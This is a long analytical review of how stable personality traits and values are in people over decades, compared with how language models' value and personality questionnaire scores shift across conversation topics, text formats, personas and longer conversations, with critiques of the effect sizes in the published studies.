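*Personality over time* (2021), a historical review on the psychology blog Replication Index, uses old studies to estimate how stable personality traits are. The correlation is .96 after one year, which implies roughly .65 after ten if the rate of change is constant. These figures must exclude measurement error, since raw scores correlate at only about .78 after two weeks. According to the review, the rate of change may not be constant, in which case the estimate could be too low over long periods.

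A second model adds a floor *f*, a level below which the correlation never falls:

*r*(*t*) = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*ᵗ

Fraley and Roberts argued in 2005 that as the time between two measurements of a trait grows, the correlation between them levels off above zero. Damian and colleagues describe Fraley and Roberts's reasoning: random events push people away from their earlier positions, but some influences, such as genes, stay the same throughout life. These influences affect both measurements however far apart they are, which keeps them correlated. Fraley and Roberts estimated that raw correlations starting in adolescence level off at about .20, but none of their data spanned more than 30 years.

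Correcting .20 for a reliability of .78 gives a floor of about .26. If the one-year correlation is .96, the yearly rate *s* in the second model is (.96 − .26) / (1 − .26), or .946. Since .946⁵⁰ is about .062, the predicted correlation over 50 years is .26 + .74 × .062 = .31. The last column gives the floor model's results multiplied by .78, which is what a researcher would see in raw scores.

| Interval | Constant rate, no floor | With a floor of .26 | With a floor, raw scores |
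|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | .96 | .96 | .75 |
| 10 years | .66 | .68 | .53 |
| 50 years | .13 | .31 | .24 |

The two models predict nearly the same values after ten years, so most longitudinal studies can't show which is right. After 50 years their predictions are far apart, and the observed values of .31 (corrected) and .23 (raw) fit the model with a floor. The match is this close partly by luck, since the inputs come from different questionnaires and age groups.

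The American study alone doesn't prove that there is a floor. Teenagers change rank faster than adults, so the curve would flatten as they grew older even if the correlation were heading for zero. Terracciano and colleagues provide better evidence, because they studied stability after age 30, over periods of up to 42 years, and also found that the correlations declined towards a level above zero. Damian and colleagues add that a 2016 meta-analysis by Anusic and Schimmack conflicts with the idea that stability disappears. Nobody knows how high the floor is for people first tested at 30, but it is probably higher than for people first tested at 16.

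### Whether traits can stand in for values

No study has measured the same people's values 50 years apart, so the trait figures are useful here only if values change in a similar way. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two directly. The study measured 20 narrow values in 2,875 Australian adults, whose average age was 54, and again two years later. Of them, 2,424 also filled in a questionnaire on 15 narrow traits both times.

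An ordinary correlation summarizes the whole sample in one number. Lake and colleagues also used quantile correlations, which estimate how closely the two sets of scores move together around a chosen point in the distribution. The 20th percentile represents people who hold a value weakly, and the 80th percentile represents people who hold it strongly. Each calculation uses the whole sample but weights scores above and below the chosen point differently. The table shows averages over all the values and traits.

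| | Ordinary correlation | Around the 20th percentile | Around the 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 values | .55 | .36 | .77 |
| 15 traits | .75 | .78 | .74 |

Traits were about equally stable whether people had a lot or a little of them, but most values were much more stable in people who cared about them. For the value of power through wealth, stability rose from .25 at the 20th percentile of importance to .92 at the 80th. Lake and colleagues suggest that people act on their most important values more often and that each such act strengthens the value, while a weakly held value shifts with circumstances and mood. The two benevolence values, however, were no more stable in people who cared a lot about them than in people who cared little, and the security values showed no clear trend. The sample also ranked these values highest. The researchers attribute the exceptions to social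 norms, which push everyone to act on these values however much or little they personally care.

Part of the contrast could come from the scoring. Participants repeatedly picked the most and least important values from sets of five instead of rating each one. The researchers converted the counts into a ratio score from 0.25 to 4, on which a value picked equally often as most and least important scores about 1. This squeezes the lower half of the scale and stretches the upper half, which by itself tends to make quantile correlations rise towards the top. Lake and colleagues found that neighbouring values were also more closely related at high levels of importance when they used ordinary ratings. This is evidence that the contrast is not purely an artefact of the scoring, but the analysis did not repeat the two-year comparison. The overall gap between .55 and .75 is also uncertain, because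 the value questionnaire had one item per value and the trait questionnaire had four per trait.

Trait stability therefore seems to be a fair guide to the stability of strongly held values, but it probably overestimates the stability of the rest. In a ranking of ten values, the bottom half may change order while the top stays the same. For people who are older at the start, however, the trait curve may underestimate how stable values are. It gives a correlation of .64 over twelve years, whereas the corrected figure for adults in the Dutch values panel was about .83. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the curve describes people who start as teenagers and the Dutch correction treats one year of real change as error. A reasonable guess for the corrected correlation over 50 years is about .3 for a teenager's values, and it is likely to be higher for a 30-year-old's.

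### What life events do

Life events change personality, though usually not by much. Damian and colleagues summarise a review of studies that measured people before and after major transitions. A first romantic relationship tended to raise extraversion and lower neuroticism. Moving from school to university or work raised agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and lowered neuroticism. Damian and colleagues describe these effects as relatively modest and the evidence as preliminary. They could not test for these effects in their own participants because they lacked the necessary data on their experiences.

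Such transitions change people's rank order only if they affect some people more than others. On a typical trait, 40 per cent of the Americans showed reliable change and 60 per cent did not, which suggests that ageing effects common to everyone explain only part of how their personalities changed.

Lake and colleagues cite evidence that adults' values also change after emigration, personal upheavals and crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic. They expect people's most important values to change less than their other values after such events, but no one seems to have tested this yet.

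## How far a model's average scores move when the context changes

Vecchione and colleagues followed young adults for eight years, and the largest shift in their average scores was 0.53 standard deviations, for conformity. Researchers have reported a Cohen's *d* of 5.86 for a language model that answered the same kind of questionnaire in two different contexts. The two figures are divided by different standard deviations, so the model didn't necessarily move eleven times as far. A fair comparison requires converting both figures back to points on the answer scale.

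### The 2023 experiment

Kovač and colleagues (2023) tested whether text unrelated to values changes a model's answers to the PVQ-40. The model was the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI used in ChatGPT at the time. The researchers varied the context in three experiments.

In one experiment, GPT-3.5 first had a short conversation with GPT-4, which acted as a human user. The two models played chess, discussed a history question, wrote a poem, corrected a sentence's grammar or told jokes. The researchers then sent the portrait from the questionnaire as the user's next message. In another experiment, they skipped the conversation and presented the question as an ordinary chat message, inside a Python or C++ program, in a LaTeX document or in a configuration file. The Python version, for example, listed the six answers as entries in a dictionary and ended where the program was about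 to look one up. In the last experiment, each portrait followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on classical music, gospel, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz or reggae.

GPT-3.5 answered one portrait at a time, as in the 2024 study. The researchers ran the whole questionnaire 50 times in each context, with a new random order of the six answers each time, which gave 50 scores for each value. To calculate *d*, they divided by the pooled standard deviation of these scores, treating each answer order as a participant. They argue that varying the answer order makes a result robust, as testing many people does in psychology, but they admit that the analogy is imperfect.

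The table shows the results alongside the human studies the researchers chose for comparison. The averages are calculated from the published effect sizes, regardless of the direction of the shifts.

| What changed | Average *d* over all values and pairs of contexts | Largest *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation topic (GPT-3.5) | 1.4 | 4.33: universalism, lower after jokes than after a poem |
| Text format (GPT-3.5) | 1.4 | 5.86: power, higher in C++ than in chat |
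| Wikipedia paragraph (GPT-3.5) | 0.75 | 2.89: tradition, higher after gospel than after heavy metal |
| Eight years (young adults) | 0.23 | 0.53: conformity, higher |
| Two years (children aged 10 to 12) | 0.14 | 0.30: self-direction, higher |
| A 33-minute adventure film (teenagers) | 0.20 | 0.52: conformity, lower |

The film came from an experiment designed to change teenagers' values. In another such experiment, young adults read a scientific testimony about how kind people are, and their benevolence score rose by 0.53. Between any two contexts, GPT-3.5's score on at least one value shifted by more than 0.53. Kovač and colleagues conclude that trivial changes of context alter a model's expressed values more than years of development alter a person's. They also found that conversation topic and text format had statistically significant effects on all ten values, and the Wikipedia paragraphs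 on all except power.

The conversation figures probably contain an error. Universalism and self-direction have the same *d* to two decimal places in five of the ten topic pairs, including the 4.33 in the table. One column probably overwrote part of the other, so the average of 1.4 for conversations is approximate.

The largest shifts also may not reflect real changes in values. When the format changed from chat to C++, benevolence, universalism and self-direction fell steeply, while power and achievement rose. Chat models usually place benevolence and universalism near the top and power near the bottom, so the profile became flatter. It was also flatter after jokes than after a poem. A model would produce this pattern if its answers depended less on the portraits and were more often middling, even if it valued power no more than before. Kovač and colleagues note a related problem in comparing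 models, since some weak models look stable because they fail at the task and give the same response to every question.

### What Cohen's *d* divides by

One model's scores can vary much less across answer-order permutations than scores vary between people. A half-point shift that gives a *d* of 0.5 in people, with a standard deviation of 1.0, gives 3.3 in a model with a standard deviation of 0.15. The model's *d* mainly shows how easily researchers can tell the two contexts apart despite the shuffled answers, not whether the shift is large compared with the differences between people.

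The study's published data allow a rough estimate of the shifts in scale points. In a different set of runs, Kovač and colleagues told models to give extra importance to particular values, and they report the variance of the resulting PVQ-40 scores over permutations. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so multiplying the square root of the variance by 5 gives the standard deviation in points on the six-point scale.

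Results from one of the weakest models can be used to check this conversion. A model that always picks the same letter, regardless of the answers' content, gets a random score each time the researchers shuffle the options. The variance of a random whole number from 1 to 6 is 35/12, or 2.92, which becomes 0.117 on the rescaled range. The published variance for the instruction-following version of RedPajama-INCITE, a small open model, is also 0.117. The conversion therefore seems right, and that model's answers probably depended only on the letters.

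The next table applies the conversion to six models that the researchers compared across the five text formats. The second column gives their summary figure, the average *d* over all values and pairs of formats.

| Model | Average *d* | Standard deviation over permutations (points) | Implied average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 1.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Upstage LLaMA 66B | 0.97 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.7–0.8 |
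| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.95 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Upstage LLaMA 2 70B | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.43 | not published | – |
| OpenAssistant 30B | 0.38 | 1.1–1.4 | 0.4–0.5 |

OpenAssistant was the most stable model by average *d*, but in scale points its scores moved about as far as those of the June version of GPT-3.5 and further than those of Upstage's LLaMA 2. Its *d* is low because its answers depended so heavily on the order of the options that the divisor was more than twice as large. Part of its average *d* of 0.38 is also due to chance, because with 50 permutations in each context, two sets of scores drawn from the same distribution would still give an average absolute *d* of about 0.16.

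By these estimates, the average shift is between a third and four fifths of a point, where one point is the distance between "like me" and "somewhat like me". The estimates are rough because a model's answers may vary more or less when it follows instructions to value something than when it has just read a piece of code.

If people's scores on a value have a standard deviation of about one point, the young adults' average shift of 0.23 was about a quarter of a point over eight years. The March version of GPT-3.5 moved about three times as far between text formats, although its average *d* was about six times theirs. The model study divides shifts by the random scatter in the model's scores, and doing the same for the young adults also gives a ratio of about three. Their questionnaire had a reliability of about .80, estimated from their correlations over time, so the random scatter in one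 person's scores would be √(1 − .80), or about 0.45, of the standard deviation between people. Dividing by that scatter raises their average *d* from 0.23 to about 0.5 and their largest from 0.53 to 1.2, so the model's average of 1.4 is a little under three times theirs.

Even this comparison favours the people, because it sets a single model against a group, whose average can stay still while its members change. The corrected rank-order correlation of about .82 suggests how far individuals moved. If the spread of true scores stayed the same, the standard deviation of individual changes would be

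√[2 × .80 × (1 − .82)] = 0.54

in units of the observed standard deviation between people. The typical person would then have moved about 0.4 of a standard deviation away from the group's trend, or 0.4 of a point if the standard deviation is one point. That is within the range of the model estimates. The 2023 models therefore shifted between text formats by roughly as much as one person's values shift over eight years, or up to about twice as much. That is still a lot for a change of file format, but it is far from the ratio of eleven that the two largest figures suggest.

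### Other ways to measure a shift

The divisor also depends on which variations researchers include. Kovač and colleagues varied only the order of the answers. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) uses five versions each of the instructions, the wording of every questionnaire item and the labels for the answers, such as Roman numerals or lower-case letters. If a study counted all this variation as noise, the same shift between contexts would produce a smaller *d*.

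Some recent studies avoid the standard deviation altogether. The method in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measures how far each of Schwartz's values moves from a neutral baseline, in absolute terms, as a contextual influence becomes stronger. At each of five levels of pressure *p*, the researchers record the displacement and fit the curve

displacement = *χp* − *γp*²

where *χ* describes how strongly the value responds to light pressure and *γ* how quickly the response levels off. A human study could report its results in the same units, which would make them directly comparable.

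Dividing by the average score instead of the standard deviation makes the result depend on how researchers number the answers. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which gave the PVQ-40 to ten models, checks how much the wording of the prompt matters using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. A standard deviation of 0.2 around an average of 4 gives 5 per cent, but if the lowest answer counts as 0 instead of 1, the average becomes 3 and the same standard deviation gives 6.7 per cent.

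### Question order, wording and reasoning

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the 2023 study left open whether larger models would answer more steadily. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters and collected more than two million responses. Their framework, PERSIST, uses two questionnaires with five-point scales, one with 44 items on the Big Five traits and one with 27 items on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They asked the questions one after another within a conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers, and repeated this with 250 different question orders. They report the standard deviation of a model's answers to each question across those runs.

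Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. The figure doesn't support so strong a claim, because it describes single questions, while a trait score averages about nine of them. If the errors in different questions were independent, a standard deviation of 0.3 would shrink to 0.3 / √9 = 0.1 for the trait. If the errors were all in the same direction, it would stay at 0.3. The American personality questionnaire has a two-week retest reliability of .78, which implies a random error of √(1 − .78), or 0.47, of the standard deviation between people. If that standard deviation is 0.7 points on a five-point scale, the error is about 0.33 points. The largest models may therefore be no noisier than people who take the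 same test twice, although the researchers did not test people in this way. Some of the models' steadiness may also be a side effect of extreme scores. Larger models described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic than most people do, and answers already at the end of the scale can't vary much.

The researchers then changed other things about the test.

- **Wording.** They wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing increased the variation beyond what reordering alone produced. In smaller models it made no significant difference.
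- **Reasoning.** When a model wrote out its reasoning before answering, its answers varied more from run to run, although it usually assigned a higher probability to the answer it gave. Two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, took part in this test, and the result held for Claude too. The researchers suggest that a model produces a different justification each time and ends up with a different answer.
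- **Earlier questions.** Seeing the previous questions and answers made large models steadier and small ones much less steady.
- **Questions about human life.** A chatbot may have no sensible answer to whether it "is depressed, blue". The researchers replaced such items with ones about behaviour in text, for instance "focuses on negative aspects". The variation stayed about the same.

These results describe scatter within a type of test and do not show how far the average moves from one context to another. The scatter still matters, because *d* is the shift in the average divided by the scatter. If a newer model's answers scatter half as much and a chat about chess still moves its average score equally far, *d* doubles, and the newer model would look less stable in a study that reports only *d*.

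A model's questionnaire scores can stay nearly constant over a long conversation even as the way it writes changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models that played personas of different intensities changed their self-reports by at most 0.2 points between the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation. Over the same turns, observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed the most intense personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points.

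### Places and life events

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) chose 12 contexts that psychologists have linked to changes in people's personality. Six were places, such as a bar, a campus or a workplace, and six were life events, including marriage, divorce, the birth of a child and the loss of a job. The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b, as well as two agent systems, AutoGen and CAMEL, which add software for multi-step tasks to GPT-4o-mini. Each took a Big Five questionnaire before and after reading about its new situation. The questionnaire had 12 statements per trait, and trait scores could range from 12 to 60.

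Divorce and unemployment had the largest effects. After the text about divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, about one step per statement on the five-point answer scale. GPT-OSS-120b's neuroticism rose by up to 17.9 points, or one and a half steps per statement, after negative events. AutoGen's conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places.

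These shifts are larger than the estimates for GPT-3.5, but the prompt strongly emphasised the context. It included the model's earlier scores, a statement that the model was going through the event, the instruction "Immerse yourself fully in this situation" and a note that the place and the event might influence its reactions. A person given these instructions would probably take them as a request to act the part of someone newly divorced. The experiment therefore measures how strongly a model plays a part when prompted to.

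The researchers compare these results with a meta-analysis of people who went through the same events, and conclude that models reproduce the direction of human change but exaggerate its size. The figures for divorce don't support the claim about direction. After divorce, people's neuroticism fell by 0.07 standard deviations and their conscientiousness rose by 0.10, while GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism rose by 2.27 and its conscientiousness fell by 1.76. The model's answers are closer to the common idea of how divorce affects people than to the data.

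Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the comparison of effect sizes even more here than in the 2023 study. For extraversion after divorce, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a *d* of −18.5, with a confidence interval from −33.4 to −3.7, and GPT-4o-mini had a *d* of −1.7. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 10.3 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 6 points. Gemini's score could have fallen by at most 48 points, the span of the scale, so its standard deviation was at most 48 / 18.5, or 2.6 points, and probably much smaller. Gemini, which had the largest effect size, also gave the most reproducible answers when the researchers repeated the neutral test, with a single-test reliability of .96, against .67 for GPT-4o-mini. Yu and colleagues also re-ran trials automatically when the repeated scores disagreed too much, which reduces the scatter and inflates *d* further.

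Some of the published numbers are unusable. The effect sizes for Claude Sonnet 4 after life events are almost exact multiples of the human ones: about 1.5 times for extraversion and neuroticism, 1.4 times for conscientiousness, and 1.3 times for openness and agreeableness. Independent measurements would not produce such regular ratios. The figures for GPT-OSS-120b have the same defect. Claude's effect sizes also contradict the written results, which say its neuroticism rose by more than 14 points after negative events, while the effect size for divorce is a slight fall. The results for places have similar inconsistencies. GPT-4o-mini's figures for life events show no such pattern and agree with the text, so they are the safest to use.

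GPT-4o-mini moved much less when the researchers first gave it an explicit personality. When its instructions specified high extraversion, its extraversion score fell by 3.3 points after divorce, about a third of the drop without a specified personality. With medium extraversion, it fell by 2.9 points.

### The newest commercial models

Studies of 2026 models have found that simply repeating a test now changes scores little. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compares repeated runs of 22 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The models' profiles on two broad personality questionnaires were very stable, while scores on depression and anxiety scales varied most. Temperature also made no significant difference in *Knowing But Not Doing*.

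The effect of answer order is harder to judge. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares kinds of rewording in four open model families on factual and opinion questions, including value surveys. The average consistency of models' answers was .41 when the researchers changed the order of the options, against about .80 when they changed the labels or the format. For opinion questions, consistency under reordering was only .33. Yet in *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, reversing the order changed the average score across models by only about 0.03. The studies tested different models, but the results would be compatible even if the models were the same, because frequent changes in individual answers can cancel out in an average. A study of values that reports only averages would miss this instability, while one that reports only the consistency of single answers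 would overstate its effect on the scores.

Reversing the wording of questions also reveals an instability that repeating them does not. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares the profile from items that describe a trait directly with the profile from items that describe its opposite. A respondent who agrees with both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" gets two contradictory results. The average discrepancy between the two profiles was 0.23 for commercial models and 0.48 for open ones. Some models came close to human consistency, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus showed substantial discrepancies. The PVQ-40 has no reversed items, so if a context makes a model more inclined to agree with anything, all ten raw scores rise together, and only centring removes the effect.

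The shifts can still be very large when researchers deliberately try to change newer models' scores. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports six models' scores for Schwartz's ten values under prompts that favour a value, are neutral towards it or oppose it. The centred scores run from about −2.1 to 2.4. The table shows the gap between the favourable and opposing prompts, averaged over the ten values, and the three scores for power.

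| Model | Average gap | Power: in favour / neutral / against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 1.3 | −0.42 / −1.95 / −1.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9 | 0.70 / −1.67 / −1.83 |
| Claude 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.63 / −1.77 / −1.94 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.6 | 1.82 / −1.55 / −1.91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.5 | 2.42 / −1.61 / −1.71 |
| Gemini 3 | 3.6 | 2.42 / −1.41 / −1.91 |

With a neutral prompt, the six models scored nearly the same on power, close to the bottom of the scale. With a favourable prompt, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro moved almost to the top, while GPT-5.6 stayed below the middle. GPT-5.6 shifted less than the older GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek V4 Pro shifted more than the older V3.2. *AuAu* also reports differences between models. An authoritarian system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation) moved most models from disagreeing with authoritarian statements to agreeing with them. The effect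 was largest for Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved in the opposite direction.

None of these 2026 results comes from repeating the 2023 test, which put an unrelated chat before a values questionnaire, so the size of incidental shifts in the newest models is uncertain. The deliberate prompts give a rough upper limit, since a conversation about chess should move a model less than a prompt that takes sides on the value itself. This limit is informative for GPT-5.6, whose scores differed by an average of only 1.3 points between opposite prompts. For Gemini 3 the average difference was 3.6 points, nearly the full range of the scores, so the limit rules out almost no incidental shift.

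## Whether simulated people keep their rank order across conversations

Rank-order stability is measured by comparing individuals with one another, so researchers studying it in a language model need individuals to rank. In 2023, Kovač and colleagues ranked repeats of the questionnaire that differed only in the order of the answer options. In 2024, they ranked characters that the model played. The characters are a much better substitute for people than the shuffled repeats, which are a poor one, and nearly all the useful evidence on models' rank order comes from the characters.

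### Ranking shuffled questionnaires

In the 2023 study, Kovač and colleagues measured rank-order stability by treating 50 permutations of the answer order given to GPT-3.5 as 50 people. For example, they ranked the 50 by their tradition scores after a conversation about chess, ranked them again after some jokes, and correlated the two rankings. Averaged over the ten values, the correlation was .36 across conversation topics, .37 across text formats and .54 across Wikipedia paragraphs. All three are below the correlations for children over a two-year interval (.57) and young adults over an eight-year interval (.66). Kovač and colleagues conclude that rank order is less stable in ChatGPT than in people.

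But the 50 permutations don't have different values, because they are all the same model. Suppose that the model's score on one value, with answer order *i* in context *c*, is

*x*ᵢ꜀ = *v*꜀ + *b*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ꜀

Here *v*꜀ is the model's average score in that context. The term *b*ᵢ is whatever answer order *i* adds in every context. If the model tends to choose the letter A, for example, an order that often puts "very much like me" there will always give high scores. The rest, *e*ᵢ꜀, is noise that differs between contexts. A correlation between two contexts subtracts each context's average, which removes *v*꜀ completely. If the noise is unrelated to everything else, what remains is

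*r* = Var(*b*) / [Var(*b*) + Var(*e*)]

The formula no longer includes the importance that the model gives to the value, so the coefficient measures how consistently the order of the options distorts the answers. Three hypothetical models illustrate the consequences, assuming that the same 50 option orders recur in every context.

| Imaginary model | Its 50 scores in one context | Permutation-order *r* |
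|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer to a portrait, wherever that answer stands in the list | all identical | undefined |
| Does the same, except for rare random slips | nearly identical | about 0 |
| Ignores the portrait and always picks the letter A | widely scattered | 1 |

The model that ignores the questions has a perfect correlation coefficient. The coefficient is undefined for the model with perfectly steady answers, because its scores have no spread and the formula divides zero by zero.

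Kovač and colleagues also did the reverse, ordering the contexts by score within each permutation and correlating the permutations. The correlations were .42 for conversation topics, .54 for text formats and .48 for Wikipedia paragraphs. Here *b*ᵢ drops out and *v*꜀ stays, so a high correlation suggests that the context affects the score strongly and in the same way however the researchers shuffle the options. A model whose scores didn't react to the context would get about zero.

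Kovač and colleagues compared six models across text formats by averaging the two coefficients, and counted a higher average as more stable. The two versions of GPT-3.5 ranked highest, at .50 and .46, although their average scores had moved by 0.95 and 1.4 standard deviations. OpenAssistant and Zephyr, whose average scores had moved least, ranked lowest, at .30 and .11. The figures for text formats are also hard to reconcile with one another. GPT-3.5's benevolence score was four standard deviations lower in C++ than in chat. A gap that large should put the formats in much the same order in most permutations, but the published correlation for benevolence is .04.

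### Ranking personas

Personas avoid most of these problems, because they are supposed to differ in their values. Kovač and colleagues used two populations of personas in *Stick to your role!*. The first was 60 characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's fiction, including Frodo and the giant spider Shelob. The researchers chose characters by the length of their Wikipedia pages, then adjusted the list to include more women and villains. Gollum and Sméagol are listed separately, although they are the same character. The second population was 50 famous people, including Mother Teresa, Albert Einstein, Elvis Presley and Joseph Stalin.

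1. The researchers tell the model who it is, for example Gandalf.
2. They tell a second copy of the same model to act as a human using a chatbot, to reply in one sentence at a time, and whom the chatbot is pretending to be.
3. They write the human's opening message, which sets one of the same five kinds of topic as in 2023: chess, grammar, a joke, a poem or history (the battle of Hastings).
4. The two copies exchange messages, three of them in the main experiment.
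5. The researchers add each of the 40 portraits separately as the human's last message and record the most probable letter.
6. They score the answers and centre them, which gives the persona ten value scores.
7. They repeat all this for every persona and topic, correlate the order of the personas between each pair of topics, and average over pairs and values. They then do everything again with other random answer orders, five times in all, and average the results.

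For the Tolkien characters this takes 60 × 5 × 40 × 5 = 60,000 questions per model.

The formula for *r* makes sense when it is applied to personas. The numerator now contains the variance between personas instead of the variance due to answer order, and the denominator adds the variance from conversations affecting some personas differently from others. If a chat about chess makes every character care more about conformity by the same small amount, *r* doesn't change. The coefficient also depends on how different the personas are. Gandalf and Sauron are so far apart on benevolence that a fair amount of noise won't reverse their order, whereas two ordinary people in their twenties may be half a point apart. A model that plays its characters well should therefore easily get a high *r*.

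None of the 21 models did. The table gives the published coefficients for the best ones.

| Model | Tolkien characters | Famous people |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | .43 | .50 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight | .30 | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | .28 | – |
| Qwen-72B | .24 | .46 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | .20 | – |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | .15 | – |

Mixtral and Mistral are open models from the French company Mistral, and Qwen is a family of open models from China's Alibaba. Meta's LLaMA-2 and Microsoft's small Phi families showed little stability with either population. The highest coefficient, .50, is below both human figures that Kovač and colleagues use.

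Mixtral did give its characters plausible values. The researchers asked GPT-4 to sort the 60 Tolkien characters into good, evil and mixed, and reduced Mixtral's scores to two dimensions. The good characters lay on one side, the evil ones on the other and the mixed ones between them, though the two dimensions covered only 41 per cent of the variation in the scores. The broad difference between heroes and villains seems to have held when the topic changed, while the finer order, such as whether Aragorn values tradition more than Legolas does, mostly did not.

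Kovač and colleagues suggest that training a model to avoid harmful behaviour also makes it worse at playing villains and controversial historical figures. They use this to explain the small drop between the two versions of GPT-3.5, though OpenAI did not publish details of what it had changed. Instruction training did not always make role-play worse, however. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct did better than its base model. The two instruction-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model differed widely, so the training data probably matter more than size alone.

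The choice of the five topics might have skewed the results, so the researchers tested two of the best models in nine more contexts, with a single answer order. Over all 14 contexts, the correlations averaged .33 for Mixtral and .22 for Mistral. Contexts with a longer opening message tended to give lower correlations.

Some of the shortfall must come from noise caused by the order of the answer options. Correcting the human figure of .66 for measurement error raises it to about .82. To make the same correction for a model, researchers would have to give each persona the questionnaire twice after the same conversation, reshuffling the options the second time. Kovač and colleagues report correlations only between topics, so it is unknown how much of the gap between .50 and 1 is due to the conversation.

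### Donations, stolen gold and prayer

A persona's behaviour might be stable even if its questionnaire answers are not, or the reverse, so Kovač and colleagues wrote three tasks in which the persona chooses what to do.

| Task | Population | Choice | Highest rank-order *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | Tolkien characters | how many of ten silver coins to give a beggar | .31, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct |
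| Stealing | Tolkien characters | whether to keep a lost bag of gold, hand it in or take it to its owner | .16, GPT-3.5 (November 2023) |
| Religion | famous people | how much time to set aside for prayer, meditation or holy texts | .68, Qwen-72B |

In the first two tasks, the beggar or the owner of the bag had one of 100 names, 20 for each of five races (elves, dwarves, orcs, humans and hobbits). The researchers averaged each persona's choices by race and treated the five averages like scores on five values. They then checked whether the persona that gave more to orcs than the others did after a joke also did so after a game of chess.

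Religion was by far the most stable, and Qwen-72B scored much higher on it than on the questionnaire with the same famous people (.68 against .46). The population includes two popes, the Dalai Lama and Stalin, and most of the training text about them discusses or implies how religious they were, so a model can almost answer from the name alone. By contrast, Tolkien's books contain very little from which a model could infer whether Éowyn gives a beggar four coins or eight.

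The researchers attribute the low correlations for stealing to the difficulty of the task. Another possible reason is that a model trained to behave well returns the gold whichever persona it is playing. The personas would then hardly differ, and their order would be mostly noise. A correlation near zero can therefore mean either that the personas change order between conversations or that they differ too little to rank reliably.

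Among the most stable models, personas with higher scores on universalism and benevolence gave more money, and those with higher scores on power and achievement gave less, as Schwartz's theory predicts. The relationship was weak, with a correlation below .3 between Mixtral's benevolence scores and its donations, but unstable measurements can't correlate strongly. If we treat the coefficients between topics as reliabilities, with .43 for the questionnaire and .31 for donations, the highest correlation we could expect is √(.43 × .31), or about .37. This ceiling is rough because the researchers compared answers and donations after conversations on the same topic, which may have pushed both in the same direction. Still, a correlation a little below .3 isn't much evidence that the characters act against the values they report.

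### Longer conversations

Kovač and colleagues repeated the test in longer conversations, of up to 43 messages, with their most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, playing the Tolkien characters. The average rank-order correlation fell from .42 after 3 messages to .166 after 35, then barely changed, reaching .162 after 43.

Over the same conversations, each character's own order of priorities stayed about as stable as before. This combination suggests that the characters were becoming more alike. To check, the researchers gave Mixtral the questionnaire with no persona and no conversation, and averaged the rankings over 50 answer orders to get its neutral profile. As conversations grew longer, the characters' profiles, including those of Gandalf and Sauron, moved closer to this neutral profile.

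The formula for *r* shows roughly how large this effect is. A correlation of .42 means that the variance between personas is .42 / .58, or 0.72 times the noise variance, and .162 means that it is 0.19 times the noise variance. If the noise stayed the same, the standard deviation between personas shrank to √(0.19 / 0.72), or about half its earlier value. The noise may also have grown, in which case the personas converged less than that.

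To look for the second process too, the researchers compared the characters' order when no conversation came before the questionnaire with their order after each topic. The correlation with this starting order also fell as conversations got longer, but it was always higher than the correlation between two topics. One would expect this if each topic pulls the characters away from the starting order in its own direction. The correlation between two topics is then lowered by both shifts, and is roughly the product of the two correlations with the starting order.

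All of this rests on one model and one population. Kovač and colleagues suspect that instruction training is responsible, because it is aimed at producing assistants. In another 2024 experiment, Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation between two copies of LLaMA-2-70B. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), they hypothesise that the instruction setting the persona has less and less weight in the calculation of the next word because it stays the same length while the conversation grows. A drift towards the neutral profile fits this account, since a model that gives its persona no weight answers as if it had none. The account doesn't by itself explain why the curve flattened at .16 instead of falling to zero. The character's name may keep some influence, because the conversation contains lines written in that character's voice.

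### The leaderboard

Flowers Team has continued the test as a public leaderboard. In August 2026 it listed 31 open models, 14 of which had a rank-order stability above the young adults' .66. The most stable were Qwen2.5-VL-72B (.813), Llama 3.3 70B (.810) and QwQ-32B (.809), a Qwen model that reasons before answering. Two years earlier, the highest figure in *Stick to your role!* was .50.

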